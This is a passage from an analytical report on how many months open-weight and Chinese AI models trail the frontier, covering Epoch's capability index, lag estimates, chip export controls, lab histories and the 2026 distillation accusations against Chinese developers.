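C is the model's capability. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50 percent, and s sets how steeply scores rise around that point. If a benchmark has a D of 150 and an s of 0.2, a model at 140 should score 12 percent and one at 160 should score 88 percent. Software finds the values of C, D and s that best reproduce all the known scores, so the models don't all have to take the same tests. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, is at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 is at 150.

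To turn the index into months, analysts look up when the leader passed the follower's score. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a good example:

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 18, 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 11, 2025 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 5, 2026 | 155.9 |
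| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 20, 2026 | 151.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro came out five months before Kimi K2.6 and scored higher, so the gap may be longer than five months. GPT-5, which scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.6, came out 8.4 months before it. A straight line between the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scores reaches Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6 in late September 2025, which gives a gap of 6.8 months.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, for example, runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Epoch's main method therefore treats a follower as level with an older model unless the older one is significantly better. If Kimi K2.6 counted as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, its lag on the day of release would be only 2.4 months, the time since GPT-5.3 Codex was released. The lag then grows daily until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so Epoch averages it over the period.

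### Estimates from October 2025 to October 2026

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. At times the gap had closed completely. For example, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

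For January to May 2026, Epoch found an average lag of four months and 8 index points. The lag would be six months if a follower had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with. The increase since 2025 is well within the uncertainty of the earlier figure, and Epoch changed its method between the two estimates.

Epoch AI also compared countries, using data up to December 2025. Every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and Chinese models had trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The gap was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, yet their average lag was twice that of open-weight models overall. This is partly because some of the best early open-weight models were American, and partly because Epoch counted two models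 as level in the country comparison only if their scores were within one point.

Estimates for particular skills are mostly somewhat longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found a lag of 4 to 7 months in cyberattack skills. For models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured 6 to 10 months. In a study described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, Lyptus Research put the cyber lag at 5.7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026, based on the Chinese model GLM-5.3. These groups used different tests, so the October figure isn't evidence that the gap had widened again since July.

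| Comparison | Date of estimate | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and best models, general ability | October 2025 | 3.5 |
| Chinese and American models, general ability | Data to December 2025 | 7 (range 4–14) |
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability | May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Open-weight and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 |
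| Open-weight and closed models, cyber (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 |

Other analysts give the gap as a percentage of performance. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October it was around 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-run China Daily.

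The gap between two models' benchmark scores can shrink even when the follower is no closer in capability. Suppose the follower in the earlier example always stays 10 index points behind the leader. Their scores on that benchmark differ by 38 percentage points when the leader is at 150, by 10 when it is at 170, and by less than 2 when it is at 180, because both models then answer nearly everything correctly. This may explain some of the reported narrowing.

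### The dispute over Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. Those three models had all come out within the previous seven weeks, so Moonshot seemed to have almost caught up.

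scaling01 disagreed, pointing out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested either vision or work as an agent. None tested long documents or cyber skills, and few tested mathematics. The estimated lag also depended heavily on which index was used:

| Method | Lag of Kimi K3 in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
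| Epoch index, nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch index, trend lines | 6.1 |

The testing company Artificial Analysis chooses the weights in its index by hand and gives 58 percent to agent tasks and short coding problems, which Kimi K3 was very good at. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. A company looking for coding help could reasonably say that Kimi K3 was six weeks behind, and a mathematician could say more than seven months. Epoch's index is meant to measure what the tests have in common, but its value for Kimi K3 was preliminary and based on only a few benchmarks.

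These figures all measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. A forecast can instead estimate when the follower will reach the leader's current level. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a stronger model than any in the table of Epoch scores. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match it 11 months after the announcement, or nearly 9 months if the two fastest-improving Chinese developers kept up their pace. This forecast assumes that past trends continue, so it is less certain than a lag measured after the follower has caught up.

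### Public tests and unreleased models

Followers do worse on tests they cannot see in advance. Another 2026 analysis covered 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private. For each benchmark, it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach a given score. DeepSeek's R1, for example, reached several scores 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The most recent lags were 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Both lags had been growing since R1 came out in January 2025.

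Open-weight models lag further on private tests than on public ones, most likely because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. If so, the public figures understate the lag, which could be even longer on customers' actual work than on private tests. But the private figures may be too high. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and those companies' software sometimes makes the models perform worse. OpenAI also had access to some FrontierMath material, which may have raised its scores.

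The measured gap was also larger on a longer task. On short cyber tasks, AISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Long tasks resemble integration problems in that one failed step can stop all the later ones. However, AISI had fewer long tests and considers the seven-month estimate less reliable.

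None of these methods covers models that the leader keeps to itself. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. An outside analyst dates a model from its release, but the company may have finished it months earlier. What matters is whether the leader waits longer than the follower:

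actual lag = measured lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

Public release dates understate the leader's advantage when the leader holds models back longer than the follower does. If the measured lag is five months, and the leader holds a model back for three months and the follower for one, the actual lag is seven months. If the leader never releases its best model, the follower can match every public model and still be behind. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, or an early version of it, from February 24, six weeks before the announcement. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing at American companies could hide about another month of their lead. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, but little is known about them.

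### What a month is worth

A lag that stays the same in months becomes more important when the leader speeds up. One way to see this is to measure models by the length of the tasks they can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind, then:

leader's task length ÷ follower's task length = 2^(L/D)

Lyptus Research found that cyber task lengths had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. scaling01 gives a doubling time of about 4 months for software engineering.

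| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag | With a 9-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 5.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.3 times | 3.0 times |
| 4 months | 2.0 times | 3.4 times | 4.8 times |

A follower seven months behind could once complete tasks about 60 percent as long as the leader's, but at the fastest rate in the table, it can complete tasks only 30 percent as long.

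Comparing the lag with the length of a product generation also helps, because submarine builders and AI companies work at such different speeds. Moonshot usually publishes a major model every six months. OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) compares that improvement to the average gap between open-weight and closed models. A submarine generation can last nine years, the time between the American *Sturgeon* and *Los Angeles* classes.

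| Follower | Lag | One generation | Lag in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet submarines, matching the *Sturgeon* class | 17 years | 9 years | 1.9 |
| Soviet submarines, matching early *Los Angeles* boats | 8 years | 9 years | 0.9 |
| Chinese AI models, average for 2023–2025 | 7 months | 6–8.5 months | 0.8–1.2 |
| Open-weight AI models, early 2026 | 4–6 months | 6–8.5 months | 0.5–1.0 |

By this measure, Chinese AI developers are about as far behind as Soviet submarine builders were in 1984. The short lags in AI are therefore weak evidence that its leaders lack integration skill. The lags may be short because AI developers get to practice more often.

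But a lag of one generation would also be normal if the lead consisted of transferable insights. A follower that learns a new method from the leader's latest model often has to wait until its own next model to use it. The length of the lag thus fits both explanations, as well as a third, that followers have too few chips.

### Chips, export controls and skill

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, blames the chips. According to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, he put the Chinese industry 6 to 18 months behind in July, mainly because of limited computing power rather than a lack of talent. This explanation is flattering to his own staff, but Epoch's estimates of the computation used in training give it some support:

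| Model | Released | Estimated operations in training | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI, US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, using about a tenth of the computation. It also scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which used more than 80 times as much computation as Kimi. Epoch calls its figures for the two American models speculative, but even if they were several times too high, Moonshot would still have used far less computation. Moonshot is evidently skilled at training models, and more chips would probably help it.

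The low figure has other possible explanations. Moonshot could use methods others had published since GPT-5's release. It may also have benefited from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In that case, part of the computation behind Kimi K2.5 happened in someone else's data center. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could weaken the effect of American chip controls for this reason.

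AISI's estimate of the cyber gap shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, even though US controls had restricted China's access to advanced chips for years. This is weak evidence against the chip explanation, because Chinese companies could rent the same chips abroad. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, cites a report by the news site The Information that rented Nvidia chips outside China were vital for training Kimi K3. He adds that Nvidia's chips provide more than 25 times as much AI computing power in 2026 as Huawei's.

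The United States moved to close this route on November 19, 2026. The new rule requires Chinese companies to get a license to use overseas clusters equivalent to about 750 or more Nvidia H100 chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major model releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

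November's reports of a nine-month gap were instead based on an October estimate by researchers at DeepSeek. They put their lag at three to six months and said it could grow to nine if they could no longer use distillation at all. The nine-month figure is therefore one company's conditional forecast, and it concerns access to American models rather than chips.

If the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to tell which restriction was responsible, because OpenAI and Anthropic began to block distillation much more aggressively in September, two months before the chip rule took effect. Both measures could also make Chinese developers' own skill matter more. A company that loses its rented Nvidia chips has to train on Huawei's, and getting a large run to work on unfamiliar hardware is an integration problem. If the gap stayed at four to seven months despite both measures, that would be strong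 evidence that Chinese developers can advance on their own.

Tilmanr and Schaeffer want to know how quickly China would catch up if American companies slowed down, which today's gap between Chinese and American models cannot show. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), they separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips, distillation and help from American models. In Gan's model, the speed of catching up depends on both the size of the gap and how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader.

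## AI developers that caught up, fell back or copied

Three companies founded in 2023 built AI models close to the world's best within three years. They began with different amounts of money, computing power and experience, so their histories are a rough test of what a newcomer needs.

| | xAI (US) | DeepSeek (China) | Moonshot (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | March 2023 | July 2023 | March 2023 |
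| Money | About $12 billion raised by the end of 2024 | Profits of a hedge fund | Over $1 billion raised in early 2024 |
| Chips | 100,000 in 2024, later 200,000 | About 10,000 bought by the fund, and 2,048 newer ones for its V3 model | Number not published |
| Experienced staff | Founders from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft | Mostly recent graduates | Founder had done research at Google and Meta |
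| Model close to the frontier | Grok 4, July 2025 | R1, January 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 |
| Months from founding | 28 | 18 | 34 |

xAI shows how far money can take a newcomer. Elon Musk recruited 11 co-founders, and in 2024 the company set up its first 100,000 chips in 122 days. Epoch AI gave Grok 4 a score of 147.4, level with OpenAI's o3, which was three months older. But xAI seems to have used its chips inefficiently, since GPT-5 scored higher a month later with about an eighth of the estimated computation.

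xAI has had trouble keeping its position. Half of its founders had left by February 2026. In November, Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, still counted it as a frontier lab but described the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI has yet to show that it can produce leading models repeatedly.

DeepSeek got close to the leading AI developers without hiring many experienced people. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that nobody on the team behind its V2 model had come back from a job abroad. However, engineers at his hedge fund had been building and running large clusters for several years before DeepSeek existed, so the company started with more absorptive capacity than its founding date suggests.

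Moonshot, a competent outsider, adopted DeepSeek's published design and improved on it. The architecture of Moonshot's Kimi K2 model closely followed that of DeepSeek's V3, and Moonshot added a training method of its own, which it said prevented sudden jumps in the loss over 15.5 trillion tokens.

Chinese companies from other industries have also started developing AI models. According to Gul, the phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo model in 2025 and within a year accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Usage depends on price as well as quality, though, and Xiaomi offered one of these models free for a time. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips. Its release is good evidence that a company can complete a large training run without Nvidia hardware, but it doesn't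 show how much time the run lost to failures.

### When a whole team moves

If the integration explanation is right, hiring a few people should not close the gap, though hiring a whole team might. Anthropic is the best example of a team that moved. Seven people from OpenAI, including leaders of its work on GPT-3, founded the company in early 2021. In March 2024 its Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. By then Amazon and Google had promised Anthropic billions of dollars, so its success doesn't show what the team could have done without that money.

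Mistral, a French company, had experienced people but much less money than the leading developers. Its founders left Google DeepMind and Meta to start it in 2023, and two of them had worked on Meta's first Llama model. Mistral released useful models within months, but according to Epoch it had not reached the frontier by the end of 2025.

Microsoft had the money to compete, and in March 2024 it hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had recently trained a model it described as close to GPT-4. Seventeen months later, the new group's first large model entered the same leaderboard in 13th place. The group had used about 15,000 chips, far fewer than xAI, and Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had restricted how large a model Microsoft could train.

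Lessons drawn from successful entrants can mislead because companies that give up, such as Inflection, attract less attention. Inflection could train a good model but had not found a profitable business. The Chinese start-up 01.AI stopped training very large models in early 2025, mainly because of the cost. These two failures fit the financial explanation better than the one based on integration, but other companies may have failed technically without announcing it.

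AI developers also tend to gain staff, money and chips together. Investors give more to famous researchers, who prefer to work where chips are plentiful. With fewer than a dozen companies to compare, nobody can reliably separate the effects of the three.

### Meta's setback and recovery

Meta caught up with the leading developers and then fell back, despite its large computing resources. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model. Meta then trained Llama 4 on a cluster of more than 100,000 chips and released the first two models in April 2025. A version that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second on a leaderboard based on votes, but the version anyone could download ranked about 32nd. Meta postponed the largest model, Behemoth, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions reports that the company discussed abandoning it.

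The research firm SemiAnalysis blamed Llama 4's failure on several design choices, including a change partway through training in how the model assigned tokens to its specialized parts. It also said that Meta had struggled to turn its small experiments into one full-size run. If that is right, Meta failed at integration, specifically in choosing and combining methods. Machine failures are an unlikely cause, since Meta's engineers were among the best at keeping large clusters running.

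Meta responded by building a new laboratory. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. It also recruited dozens of researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reportedly offering some more than $100 million each.

The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out on April 8, 2026, nine months after the laboratory opened and a year after Llama 4. Epoch AI scored it at 155.1, one point below OpenAI's five-week-old GPT-5.4. The first models to score higher than Muse Spark had appeared on February 5, so Meta was about two months behind. The uncertainty range for Muse Spark's score is wide, from 151.5 to 163.7. Two weeks after its release, GPT-5.5 raised the top score to about 158.

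Meta's experience is evidence that integration is hard, since the company failed seriously despite its money and chips. It is also evidence that a company can rebuild the skill within about a year, much less time than the *Astute* program needed after Britain let its submarine skills lapse. Meta still had its data centers, its software and many of its engineers, and it could hire people who had recently trained frontier models elsewhere, whereas few submarine yards could recruit dozens of their rivals' designers.

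Meta's recovery does not show whether the new staff brought a few important insights or a better way of working together. Both are plausible, because they came in large numbers and Meta reorganized around them. One good model also does not prove that Meta can produce them regularly, and Gul did not include Meta among the three main contenders in November.

Google recovered earlier and more slowly. Interconnects says Google took the longest of the leading companies to get its organization right, after several reorganizations and a muddled launch of its Bard chatbot in 2023. Google combined its two main AI laboratories in April 2023. By November 2025, its Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5 by 3.5 points on Epoch's index.

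Apple decided to buy a model from Google. It had announced a more capable version of its assistant Siri in June 2024 and postponed it the following March. In January 2026 the two companies announced that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini. Press reports had put the price at about $1 billion a year. The deal will give Apple better products, but Apple still depends on Google for the next improvement. Apple had spent much less on data centers than Meta, so its difficulties do not show what a full effort would have achieved.

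### Do followers save on experiments?

If insights transfer easily, a follower should be able to skip many of the leader's experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) looked for this saving by comparing the spending of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Both Chinese companies had disclosed their spending before going public.

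To estimate what a final training run cost, they used this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch estimates that training Z.ai's GLM-4.6 took 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip running at a quarter of its peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 4.9 million hours, which would cost about $10 million at $2 an hour. Other plausible values for efficiency and price put the cost between $5 million and $25 million.

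| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024–September 2025 | July 2024–June 2025 |
| Spending on research computing | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share for final runs of released models | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Spending on final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Spending on everything else | $4.5 billion | $109 million | $189 million |

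"Everything else" includes running experiments, making artificial training data and training models that the company never releases. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, as expected if it was learning from the leaders. Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Much of the difference between MiniMax and Z.ai comes from MiniMax's video models. Without the final runs for those models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research on video. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the figures are so uncertain.

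The shares would be hard to interpret even if they were exact. Suppose a follower needs a tenth of the leader's experiments and its final run is also a tenth of the size. It has saved 90 percent on experiments, yet final runs make up the same share of its spending as of the leader's. A better test would compare how much two companies spent on experiments to reach the same level of performance.

Both Chinese companies still spent several times as much on other research computing as on final runs. If they could have learned everything they needed from published papers and rumors, they could have saved most of that money. Epoch AI draws a similar conclusion and adds that know-how flows in both directions. Leading companies read their followers' papers, and researchers move from poorer companies to richer ones as well as from richer to poorer. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about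 twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

### Copying the finished model

AI developers that are behind also have two shortcuts that submarine builders never had. The first is to copy a model's weights, the parameters set during training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer in 37 minutes. The copy would be exact. By comparison, after Stalin ordered a copy of the B-29, Soviet engineers needed almost two years to fly one.

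A developer can legally copy an open-weight model's weights, subject to the license, but can get a closed model's weights only if they leak or are stolen. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them publicly online.

Anyone with enough chips can run a copied model and train it further for a particular purpose. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open-weight models. These developers get a good model without paying for pretraining.

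A company that has only a model's weights lacks the training data, the software that ran the cluster, the records of failed experiments and the skill to diagnose a training run that is going wrong. Unless it learned to train its own models, it would fall behind again as soon as the original developer released a better one.

This distinction may weaken as models become better at research. Someone who copied the weights of a model that can write training software and monitor runs would also gain many capable assistants. They would still need chips, data and the judgment to decide which experiments to run.

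### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation, the second shortcut, does not require the weights. The term originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to each possible next token. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, companies that sell access to a model do not reveal enough for outsiders to do this. Outsiders use the model's text instead:

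1. The follower collects a large number of tasks.
2. The stronger model, called the teacher, answers them, ideally with its reasoning.
3. Software or another model removes the bad answers.
4. The follower trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers token by token.

The teacher can also grade a student's answers during reinforcement learning or clean up other training data.

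Training a model on a stronger model's answers can improve it far more than reinforcement learning does. With reinforcement learning alone, Qwen2.5-32B scored at most 50 percent on the AIME mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model on answers from R1, it scored 72.6 percent, according to figures in Epoch AI's article, compared with 79.8 percent for R1 itself. Smaller models trained on R1's answers scored lower, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent.

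An AI model's answers are useful material for training other models, so every customer receives a little of what the developer achieved. A submarine builder can't copy a rival this way, because recording a quiet submarine shows how quiet it is but not how to build one.

### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to train competing models. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusations to seven Chinese developers.

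| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
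| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |

Anthropic gave no count for the seventh company, SenseTime, which it said had bought other people's conversations with Claude.

If these figures are right, the practice grew sharply in a few months. DeepSeek's exchanges on an average day in July were more than five times the total Anthropic had reported for it in February. But the counts overstate the amount of training data. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, and that Moonshot saved at least some of them.

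Anthropic also alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its internal training infrastructure, and that SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. If so, these companies were getting help with integration itself from a competitor's product, which goes beyond copying its answers.

The US government and OpenAI made accusations too. In July, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Several researchers replied that there was no public evidence for this and pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Fable 5 had come out only 37 days before Kimi K3, as scaling01 noted, so its answers could have influenced only the last stages of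 training. Anthropic's September report said the Chinese campaigns were aimed at its older Opus models.

On September 8, US agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. After the July accusation, China insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). In September, its Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless. The ministry described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted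 against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The method is common, as the ministry says. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was using models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba to help train its next model. But those models were open-weight, whereas Anthropic's complaint is about false identities and forbidden access.

The blog Interconnected, whose author had visited most of the leading Chinese developers, objected that people were blaming a whole country for what three companies had done. Anthropic has since named seven companies, which weakens that objection. Still, the public has only Anthropic's summary of the evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports tighter controls on selling them chips.

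### Attempts to stop it

Blocking distillation is difficult because a single request looks like ordinary use. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar requests across related accounts and bans those accounts. It also shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training. It may ask customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation in April 2026, according to an article from Fudan University that cites Bloomberg.

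Followers have adapted quickly. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Alibaba lost thousands of accounts and soon moved to another set. Zhipu gave up on collecting Fable's answers about cybersecurity and, according to Anthropic, switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because their safeguards were weaker. One developer's protections are therefore less effective if a comparable model is easier to use.

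Developers can also restrict access to their best models. Anthropic said it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. But a company that sells its best model to fewer customers earns less from it.

### How much does distillation contribute?

Nobody has directly measured how much distillation contributed to the Chinese companies' progress, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published accusations do not quantify it. In February, Anthropic said that advances by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax depended "in significant part" on what they had extracted. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, was more skeptical. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect, but estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion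 tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. That is many times the 20 billion tokens of worked examples that Ai2 used for Olmo 3, and could meaningfully improve post-training.

Lambert nevertheless doubted that distillation was crucial. Training on a particular teacher model's answers sometimes makes a student model worse for reasons that are hard to predict, so using them well takes research. In reinforcement learning, a model also has to learn from its own attempts, which a follower must generate on its own chips. But he wrote this before Anthropic published the much larger numbers for the summer. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as he assumed, they would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

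Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computation a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Part of its evidence is that Olmo 3 outperformed similar open models after training on a sixth as many tokens. Ai2, its developer, had also made other improvements, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit for that case. By this reasoning, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power could use a threefold saving to do what would otherwise take 30 percent of the leader's computing power.

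The October forecast by DeepSeek's researchers of a nine-month lag without distillation implies that access to American models shortens the lag by three to six months. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation among the things China gets from the United States because it may matter a lot and would be relatively easy to fix. Lambert disagrees that it would be relatively easy to fix and considers a complete block almost impossible.

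Relying on distillation may hurt AI developers in the long term. Stenlund (2026), in *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*, cites experts who think it helps Chinese companies approach the frontier but could keep them from reaching it. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has also warned that using it could harm China. Lambert points out that a student model can overtake its teacher, as Claude Sonnet once overtook the larger Claude Opus. But Anthropic made both models and could use everything it knew about the teacher to train the student.
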